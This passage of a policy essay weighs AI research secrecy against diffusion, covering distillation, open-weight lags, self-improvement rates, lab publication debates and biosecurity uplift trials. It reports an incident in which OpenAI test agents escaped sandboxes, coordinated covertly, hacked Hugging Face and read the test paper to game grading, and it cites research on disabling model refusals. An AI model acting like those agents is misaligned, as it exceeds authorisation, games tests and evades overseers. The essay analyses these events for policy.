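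Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The law forbids them to take files or disclose trade secrets, but California, where most American frontier labs are based, does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Researchers still remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge alone can save a new employer months. Several of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Nobody seems to have measured how much time a lab saves by hiring someone who has already produced the result it wants, so this is probably the least understood way that withheld research spreads.

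Distillation trains a model on a chatbot's answers to a large number of questions, so it requires no theft or recruitment. Full worked answers teach a model more than marks of right or wrong do, so the copy can learn with much less computing power than the original needed. The lab can hide its model's intermediate reasoning, block suspicious accounts and limit how much each customer can ask, but the answers a copier wants are the same ones customers pay for. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had to fix a flaw in its developer interface in October 2026 after fraudulent distillation on a massive scale.

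Outsiders can only distill a model once they can use it, so a lab can avoid distillation by keeping the model internal. Distillation also transfers a model's abilities more readily than the methods behind them, so a rival that relies on it has to wait for the next release to copy again.

Distillation gets too much of the credit for Chinese progress. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distilling Claude clearly helped Kimi K3 but doesn't come close to explaining its capabilities. The newsletter Interconnects describes another route, in which leading American labs pay enormous sums for datasets and training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) and other labs later buy them at a steep discount. A supplier can thus pass on part of a lab's method without a security breach.

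### What the open-weight gap measures

People often judge how long secrecy lasts by how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, takes each major open-weight model and looks for the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed set of tests. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when it was released, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. The gap grows every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

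How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the skill and the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, but the cybersecurity gap on 16 October at six to seven. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model to a test they can see, which would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

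These figures matter most to labs that restrict a model because of what it can do. *More Mythos-like models are coming*, in SC Magazine UK, reports that when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, it expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to 12 months. By June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already made the debate over Mythos irrelevant. That looks premature, because even with a gap of four months, the shortest in the institute's range, the open-weight models of June would have matched the closed models of February, before Mythos appeared.

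None of these gaps measures how long a secret lasted. Even if the leader published everything, a follower might still need months to get the chips. GPT-3 is the clearest example, since the open-weight replica took 23 months even though the paper was public. A follower may also reach the same score by another method without ever learning the secret.

The choice of dates also distorts the comparison. Raschka measures the gap from the day the closed model goes on sale, but its developer may have had the underlying method for many months before that. The gap ends when somebody publishes comparable weights, although another company may have matched the model earlier and kept its weights private. The gap is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long an ability stays out of the hands of people who depend on free downloads, but it could be too short or too long for a rival lab.

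### Nuclear and cryptographic secrets

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing work that could lead to a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and reported in April that splitting a uranium nucleus released several neutrons, which could split further nuclei. Within days, physicists in Germany wrote to their government about the possibilities. The restraint took effect only in 1940, after war had begun, when American journals agreed to hold back papers on fission.

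The results that Szilard helped to keep unpublished included the finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons. This makes it a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, a much scarcer moderator. This may have delayed them by years, though historians disagree about how much the missing paper mattered, because some German scientists understood the problem of impurities. Withholding the papers also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American work on fission had disappeared from the journals, inferred that it had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

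Soviet spies then got the design itself. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier in June 1945, a month before the first American test. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. Most of the four-year delay between the American and Soviet tests came from the need to find uranium and build reactors.

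If an AI secret leaks, no remaining barrier is as strong as the need for uranium was for the bomb. Chips are the nearest equivalent, but companies sell them and rent them out by the hour, and a shortage of chips limits training a model more than using one. Anyone who stole a bomb design still had to build an industry to produce the bomb, while stolen weights are the finished product. More groups are also likely to hold the same AI secret. Only the American project, with British help, came close to a bomb during the Second World War, whereas two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day.

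Some secrets in cryptography lasted for years even though rediscovering them took no special materials. In the early 1970s, IBM designed a cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard. IBM's researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracing how the difference spreads. The National Security Agency (NSA) already knew the technique and wanted it kept secret because it worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about it by 1974, so the secret had lasted at least 16 years.

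Another secret from the same field and decade didn't last nearly as long. In 1970, James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ proposed that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. American academics, unaware of this work, published the idea in 1976 and essentially the same method in 1977.

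Both agencies were good at preventing leaks, and the secrecy ended in each case when outsiders made the discovery themselves. Few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, and they had no product or rumour from which to guess that there was an attack to look for. An AI lab today competes with thousands of researchers who watch its products for clues, and a rival can put thousands of AI agents on a promising question in a day. The encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic withheld in December 2026 are unlikely to stay hidden for 16 years.

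### How much delay to expect

A rival can rediscover a withheld idea in as little as a few days if it hears that somebody has succeeded, has a lot of computing power and can check the answer by machine. If testing the idea takes a large training run, the best available estimate of the delay is Cottier's range of one to 18 months. That range describes the period around 2020, before AI agents did much of the research, so the lower half now seems more likely.

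A method probably stays exclusive for two to six months after a product shows rivals that it works. DeepSeek took four months, and the gaps between closed and open-weight models are similar, though they are limited evidence here. A lab that uses a method only internally and doesn't disclose it might keep it exclusive for a year or more, but the evidence is thin because successful secrets of this kind leave no public record.

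Other developers will not independently produce the same weights, so a lab can keep a model's weights secret for as long as its security holds. The model's abilities are harder to keep exclusive. Most estimates are that open-weight models catch up in three to seven months, though estimates based on private tests are eight to ten months. A terrorist cell that cannot steal the weights would have to wait about that long for a substitute, while a state with first-rate hackers might be able to steal them sooner.

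## Runaway AI: the fear of speeding up self-improving systems

People who fear runaway AI think even a few months of secrecy could matter a great deal. They expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI, and they want researchers to know how to control such systems before that happens.

### From a published method to loss of control

Suppose a lab publishes a way to train a model of a given ability with half the computing power. Other developers adopt the method, and each can then train a more capable model with the computing power it already has. These models write more of the developers' code, run more of their experiments and choose more of their research directions, so the next generation also arrives sooner. After enough rounds, AI systems do nearly all the research, and people can no longer check most of it.

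Self-improving AI becomes dangerous if nobody has yet solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. A model with a slightly wrong goal could then design and train its successor. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026), Anthropic expects that only computing power would limit the pace of full recursive self-improvement. The company also warns that occasional alignment failures could build on each other, becoming more common and harder to understand, until people lose control of the systems.

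Withholding the method makes people safer only if four things are true. Progress has to depend on insights that other developers lack, and not just on chips they would have bought anyway. Some of the developers who would use the insight have to be more careless than the lab that withholds it. Controlling these systems has to be harder than making them capable, because if developers achieved both at the same time, getting there sooner would do no harm. And somebody has to use the time gained to work on safety.

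### Whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down

AI systems that do AI research might still improve slowly, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examined this in 2025 using a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power.

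Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling also takes more work. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

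length of the next doubling ÷ length of the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work. The dividing line is r = 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the difference soon becomes enormous:

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
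|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 2.4 months | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 20 months | 7 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. The acceleration at r = 1.5 could not go on forever, because software efficiency must have some limit, but nobody knows what that limit is.

The available estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated r at about 1.4 for image recognition efficiency. Davidson adjusted this figure for the differences between past research and a future in which AI does the work, and got a median of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson guesses there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years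 of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

The most common objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. In the past, the numbers of researchers and chips grew together, so it is hard to tell from historical data how much more would get done if only the number of researchers grew. A million AI researchers sharing one data centre might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. If twice as many of them got only about 1.4 times as much done, each doubling of efficiency would take about 12% longer than the last, even at r = 1.5.

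People who expect an acceleration reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments and that more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* supports them to some extent. It catalogued 36 innovations behind two recent models and estimated that developers limited to eight top-end chips could have made half of them. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the matter with data on what four AI companies spent on staff and computing. They found that researchers can substitute for chips under one set of assumptions, but not if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. An acceleration is therefore possible but far from certain.

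The value of secrecy also depends on r. If r is well below 1, publishing an insight makes better AI arrive slightly sooner without causing a runaway. If r is well above 1, a runaway is a real danger, but secrets quickly lose their value. In the r = 1.5 case above, rivals who have to work out a whole doubling for themselves need six months for the first and three weeks for the tenth. Most of the benefit of secrecy would therefore have to come early, before anyone can be sure that an acceleration is coming.

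### The case for withholding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made one of the earliest statements of this fear inside a leading lab. In late 2015 the essay *Should AI Be Open?* criticised OpenAI's plan to share its work. Sutskever accepted the core of the criticism in a response emailed on 2 January 2016 and reproduced in Internal Tech Emails, an online archive of company correspondence. He wrote that if AI made a sudden leap, which he called a hard takeoff, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" build the unsafe kind.

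Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building such a system. He wrote that "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that everyone should get the science. OpenAI (2024) published this passage during a legal dispute with Elon Musk, another co-founder, along with Musk's reply, "Yup". Sutskever also wrote in the email that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

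His argument holds only if r is high enough for a sudden leap and control is harder to achieve than capability, both of which are conditions in the chain above. He worried about readers who own a lot of hardware. This fits the finding of Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic insights have mostly helped developers with a lot of computing power, so his argument concerns a few large companies and governments much more than the general public.

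When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its size, data or training method, safety was still not the main reason for secrecy. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more salient reason, but that this would change as models became more powerful. Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* (2023), quotes him on the company's earlier openness: "Flat out, we were wrong." Sutskever conceded that letting more people study the models would improve understanding of them. In a talk at Stanford the next month, included in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he also granted that openness keeps power from concentrating among those who build AI. He still thought opening powerful future models would be irresponsible, although he described the models of the time as not that capable.

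The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that studies alignment, had less to gain commercially from secrecy. In November 2018 it became the first prominent group in the field to stop publishing by default, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). It would keep most of its results internal unless someone made a specific case for releasing them.

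MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), by its executive director Nate Soares, explains the policy with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result. It makes errors visible but doesn't speed anything up, and if MIRI's findings were like that, it should spread them widely. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. A theory of how to align AI might similarly lead other people to more powerful AI. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of finding MIRI had, because the consequences of an idea may take years to appear, so he favoured potentially very long delays before publication.

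MIRI also found that its researchers were avoiding whole areas of thought for fear of discovering something dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Soares added that few outsiders could use MIRI's half-finished ideas and that writing them up took time. He acknowledged a real drawback of secrecy, which was that it would make it harder to work with the few outsiders who shared the group's interests.

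Soares himself pointed out that the probability-theory case is less worrying if powerful AI is close. A deep theoretical idea takes years to lead to better products, and if existing methods produce powerful AI first, the idea has no time to do harm. In 2026, this weakens MIRI's argument for withholding basic theory, but not for withholding a training technique that a lab can use next week.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's secrecy policy was useful if only because it would show the community what such policies lead to. In December 2020 Soares reported that the research MIRI had begun under the policy had largely failed, and the group moved its main efforts elsewhere. Secrecy may have played no part in the failure, since basic research often fails, but it left outsiders with little to learn from the attempt.

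In 2023 Soares extended the argument to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. He supported this research and thought it was not yet close to insights that would make models much more capable. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make them safe, they would find major improvements in capability first, and that they would have to start working in private before they found them. He suggested a network of researchers at different organisations who would share findings and promise not to use them to build stronger models. He thought it much more important, though, to stop publishing work that aims directly at capability.

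In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake took a stricter position, arguing that almost any idea about AI is dangerous to publish, including ideas from people who work on safety. Leake reasoned that many more people work on making AI powerful than on making it safe, that they have far more money and chips, and that their problem is easier. A result equally useful to both groups therefore speeds up the wrong one. Leake did not accept the defence that a paper has only a small effect or that its content is already half known, because every small push in the wrong direction counts. Leake wanted researchers to share such ideas only in private with people they trust. Leake admitted that there was no infrastructure for this and suggested that researchers keep the ideas to themselves in the meantime.

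Leake's advice would bring back the problem that MIRI tried to solve. MIRI's researchers could think freely in private because they had colleagues working with them. A researcher who works alone and publishes nothing has no such colleagues and nobody to point out mistakes.

### Why safety findings may not help rivals much

Other alignment researchers replied to Leake that it is surprisingly hard to make AI more capable by accident. Most published AI papers have no effect on frontier models. Ideas are plentiful, but labs need experiments to learn which ones work. Busy engineers will ignore a clever idea from an outsider who has neither experimental results nor a strong reputation. Outsiders also tend to overestimate how new their ideas are, because they can't see what labs already do in secret. One of the critics could think of very few cases, if any, in which alignment work had produced a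 useful insight for capability.

One safety result with a very large commercial effect does not fit this reply well. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. They meant it as a step towards alignment. Labs later used the method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn raw language models into helpful assistants. It played a large part in the success of ChatGPT in 2022, which drew a great deal of money into AI. People disagree about whether somebody else would have developed the method for chatbots soon afterwards.

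The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the most important results. The critics accepted that a researcher who finds a cheaper way to train models, and confirms it experimentally, should think carefully before publishing. They disagree with Leake mainly about the rest of safety researchers' work. Leake seems to believe that most of it does nothing for safety, in which case little is lost by hiding it. But if much of it does help, hiding it slows down the people the delay is meant to benefit.

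### Christiano's argument for sharing measurements

Christiano made a broader case for openness in 2023, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested whether models were becoming dangerous and later became the independent organisation METR. His case covered test tasks, test results, descriptions of what AI agents do well and badly, and the small improvements in agent design that are hard to leave out of such descriptions. It did not cover new training methods.

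Christiano argued in part that if people learn earlier how good AI is, they invest earlier and use up easy improvements that would otherwise have come later, all at once. He guessed that speeding up AI agents by one day now would slow progress by half a day later. He also guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much for safety, because researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments take more notice. On these figures, the day lost now and the half day gained later cancel out.

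The result depends heavily on the first guess, the size of the later gain, which Christiano thought could reasonably be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days. If the gain is only 0.2 days, acceleration does more than twice as much harm as good. If it is 0.9 days, the trade is clearly favourable. An investment that makes further progress easier, as in recursive self-improvement with a high r, would be at the low end of that range or below it. Some people expect this kind of momentum, but Christiano thinks the evidence up to 2023 was against it.

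Christiano argued mainly that developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions. They may protect weights badly, or assume that a model cannot tell a test from real use or find a way around their controls. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent, and made "a wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. Developers already know roughly what their models can do, so published tests mostly inform everyone else, including policymakers.

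He also doubted that publicizing AI abilities gives developers many ideas they would not otherwise have had. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning first. This is evidence against the idea that progress depends on particular papers, although anyone with access to the model could try this trick in an afternoon.

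Christiano was most optimistic about agents built from language models. He considered them unusually safe because they work in steps that people can read, and he thought they might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). This expectation was severely tested in 2026.

### How much AI research AI does now

By 2026 AI systems were doing much of the work in AI research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale developed by Epoch AI, and means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated, meaning that it did large parts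 of the task under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

Claude has also become better at deciding what to do next, which is harder to automate than writing code. Its score on an internal test of difficult points in real research sessions rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later.

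AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up research by as much, since people still have to supervise and experiments still take time. In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of systems.

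Independent evidence of an acceleration was weaker at the time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the American government to support international work on tools to control the pace of automated AI research. It found that Anthropic's own tests suggested its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected to automate AI research completely by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR put AI's share of the tasks above 99% by 2032. IFP adds that even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, for instance if data ran short or if skill at problems with checkable answers didn't carry over to messier work.

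So the step from better AI to more AI research has largely happened, and the step from more research to faster progress has begun. The figures aren't enough to determine r, because r describes what happens when only the software improves, and Anthropic was adding chips and staff at the same time.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, and most were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other. They got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

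The agents were looking for answers to the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents left messages in a shared internal service, divided up the work and shared what they found. Some noted in their written reasoning that an attack on an outside company was probably unauthorised, but continued. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

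In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the same service in early July did not realise that agents were using it to communicate, and the tests resumed after a repair. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion. OpenAI then locked away the model's weights and delayed its largest training runs.

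The incident is strong evidence that one of the world's best-resourced labs is falling behind in controlling what its AI can do. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and OpenAI had taken measures to prevent attacks. The incident is weaker evidence of runaway AI in the full sense, because the agents were trying to raise a test score, they often got in each other's way, and OpenAI stopped them. They were also running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

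It also counts against Christiano's hope that agents would become very useful before they cheated seriously. But he had based that hope on agents assembled from steps that people would approve of one by one, and had warned about systems trained as a whole to maximise a score. OpenAI had trained these agents with rewards, and later found that attempts to get around the rules had become more common during training. The agents' written reasoning helped investigators reconstruct what happened, as Christiano would have expected. His claim that developers fail when they underestimate their own systems fits the events of May to July very closely.

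A published paper also played a small part. Once they were online, some agents read the paper and code for the hacking test to find out how it was graded. Most already had the answers they needed, but concluded from their reading that answers alone would not be enough, and kept attacking. OpenAI's version of the test used a simpler grading method, so the extra attacks gained them nothing. AI agents can misuse papers too, though discussions of information hazards usually assume that a human does. A paper that describes how people test or monitor AI agents may help them cheat.

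### Publication or work inside the labs

Most of the acceleration that people feared in 2026 came from inside a few labs. Claude does its research on Anthropic's servers, using Anthropic's unpublished methods, and OpenAI's internal model became dangerous even though no one outside the company had a copy. Frontier labs had already withheld most details of their training for years. Publishing less would have done little to prevent either development, because secrecy slows a lab's rivals but not the lab itself.

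In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks labs to slow down their own progress, not to publish less. He wants each lab to start by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks this could be done without giving up the American lead. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that President Trump called fears about AI a hoax and rejected new rules, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that companies would pace themselves.

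Amodei's reason for slowing down now is close to Christiano's view that extra time is more useful later. Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Current models offer plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the time gained by withholding a result is more useful today than it was in earlier years.

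But delay reduces the risk only if the extra time goes to safety research, and a lab that withholds a paper has not promised to use the time that way. Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety in a sample week in July, or 12% if one counts only research done by AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic calls the figures conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. If shares like these are typical of the field, delaying a rival by a month mostly gives the leading lab another month to work on capability.

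On the other hand, AI could make each hour of safety research more productive. IFP cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for several days and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar time. The problem had a numerical score that the models could try to raise. Much alignment research has no such score, so AI may speed up capability research more than safety research.

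The idea that a careful lab can protect the world by keeping its methods from careless ones has also become harder to defend, because keeping methods within the leading labs is not enough to make them safe. OpenAI had safety researchers, monitoring and a policy of secrecy, and still lost control of its agents for days. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. It still matters who gets the methods, since a less careful developer with the same model might have noticed the loss of control later or not at all.

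None of the 2026 evidence measures how much published papers speed up self-improving AI. The labs' agents use both public and secret knowledge, and nobody has separated the effects of the two. The transformer came from a public paper in 2017, and DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave every developer a working recipe for reasoning models. Past publication helped AI reach its present state, though labs with enough chips would probably have discovered much of what was published within a year or two.

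Publication could still determine how many developers can start the process. Labs find many chip-saving tricks each year, so publishing one may make little difference, but a full account of how to organise thousands of AI agents into a productive research team could let a well-equipped follower automate its research much sooner. IFP recommends protecting model weights better and guarding against distillation, but it does not ask companies to stop publishing research. The first of its 23 recommendations is that labs should publish more about how far they have automated their research and what risks they see. This information would help governments notice an acceleration early without showing a rival lab how to catch up.

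## Catastrophic misuse by people outside governments

Terrorists and criminals lack the chips and staff to start recursive self-improvement. But they could misuse a published result directly, or misuse a model that the result helped a developer build.

### The direct and the indirect chain

In the direct chain, the attacker uses published material, such as a paper that explains how to make a virus more contagious or code that breaks into a common program. In the indirect chain, a publication helps a developer build a more capable model. Attackers then get hold of the model because the developer publishes the weights, somebody steals them, or users find a way around the safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* names the same three routes, but considers terrorists less likely than large companies and governments to get AI that can create new weapons.

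Most general AI research can help terrorists only through the indirect chain, because a small group cannot train a frontier model from a paper. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one stage of post-training alone took the American start-up four weeks on about 10,500 high-end chips. But Reflection published Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, so anyone can download the trained model. Meta had released a larger open-weight model the day before, according to Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026).

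Withholding a general training method therefore affects terrorists only by delaying the models they will eventually get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a paper would bring a dangerous open-weight model forward by two months, and that such a model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by one percentage point. Withholding the paper avoids two months of that extra risk, or about a 1 in 600 chance of an attack. That could matter a lot if the attack would kill millions, but withholding the paper also delays the model's benefits for everyone else by two months.

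Some AI research does contribute directly to the risk of misuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that a small change inside a model can disable its training to refuse harmful requests. They wanted to understand how refusal works, but hobbyists soon applied the method to many open-weight models. Fine-tuning could already remove safeguards, so the paper mainly made removing them cheaper.

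Models trained on genetic data are another exception, because some of them are small. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a fairly lightweight model can design new viruses that infect bacteria, and researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute got 16 such designs to work. A well-trained biologist with bad intentions might be able to adapt a model like this without a frontier lab's budget, so publishing the model's data or code carries more risk than publishing a method for training chatbots.

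### What an attacker would need

Either chain leads to mass harm only if four conditions hold. Some group must want to cause mass harm. It must have the materials, practical skill and organisation it needs, but lack the knowledge. The paper or model must supply that knowledge. Defenders must be unable to prevent the attack or contain the damage.

A few groups have wanted to cause mass harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Armed groups also use AI. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants in West Africa had used chatbots from five companies, in some cases to help design explosive devices. But a pandemic would serve few groups' causes because, unlike a bomb, it would spread beyond the target to the attacker's own family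 and supporters.

Anthropic has said it blocked several people who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. This is weak evidence about terrorists, because some suspicious requests about pathogens seem to have come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting.

Aum Shinrikyo's history suggests that knowledge isn't the only obstacle to making biological weapons. The cult had its own laboratories, trained scientists and a lot of money, and its attempts still failed. A patient, knowledgeable chatbot might have caught some of its mistakes, but could have done little about its secrecy and chaotic management.

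Practical skill is harder to assess. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on the laboratory experience of scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even unsupervised, but needs years of experience to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They think the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience protects the public less than people assume.

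Materials are easier to control than knowledge. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian responds to Chan by arguing that AI tools for biological design are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders easily. The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Such rules would protect people even if the knowledge spread. But the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that AI agents have already beaten the median expert in tests of evading DNA order screening, so the screening will have to improve.

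### Experiments with novices

The best evidence on whether AI gives beginners the ability they lack comes from a trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without a teacher on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

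AI made no clear difference to how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at keeping cells alive (69%, compared with 55% of the others), and AI users usually got further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made success anywhere from somewhat less likely to more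 than twice as likely, but it probably didn't have a very large effect.

A modest gain on each task could still compound over a long project. If three steps were independent and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success in all three would be 2.7 times as likely. No such effect appeared in the trial, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

One explanation for the weak result is that beginners lacked manual skill, which no chatbot could give them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another, based on a review by researchers from SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants first had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right materials, but many of them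 had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from the AI.

Only 29 of the 56 AI users entered the laboratory with a plan that could work, and 12 of them succeeded. If all 56 had started with such a plan and done equally well, 41% would have succeeded instead of 21%. But people who chose a good plan may also have been more careful in other ways, so better advice might not have helped the rest as much. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what a beginner could do today.

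A repeat of the trial could also be out of date by the time it was published. The first one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026).

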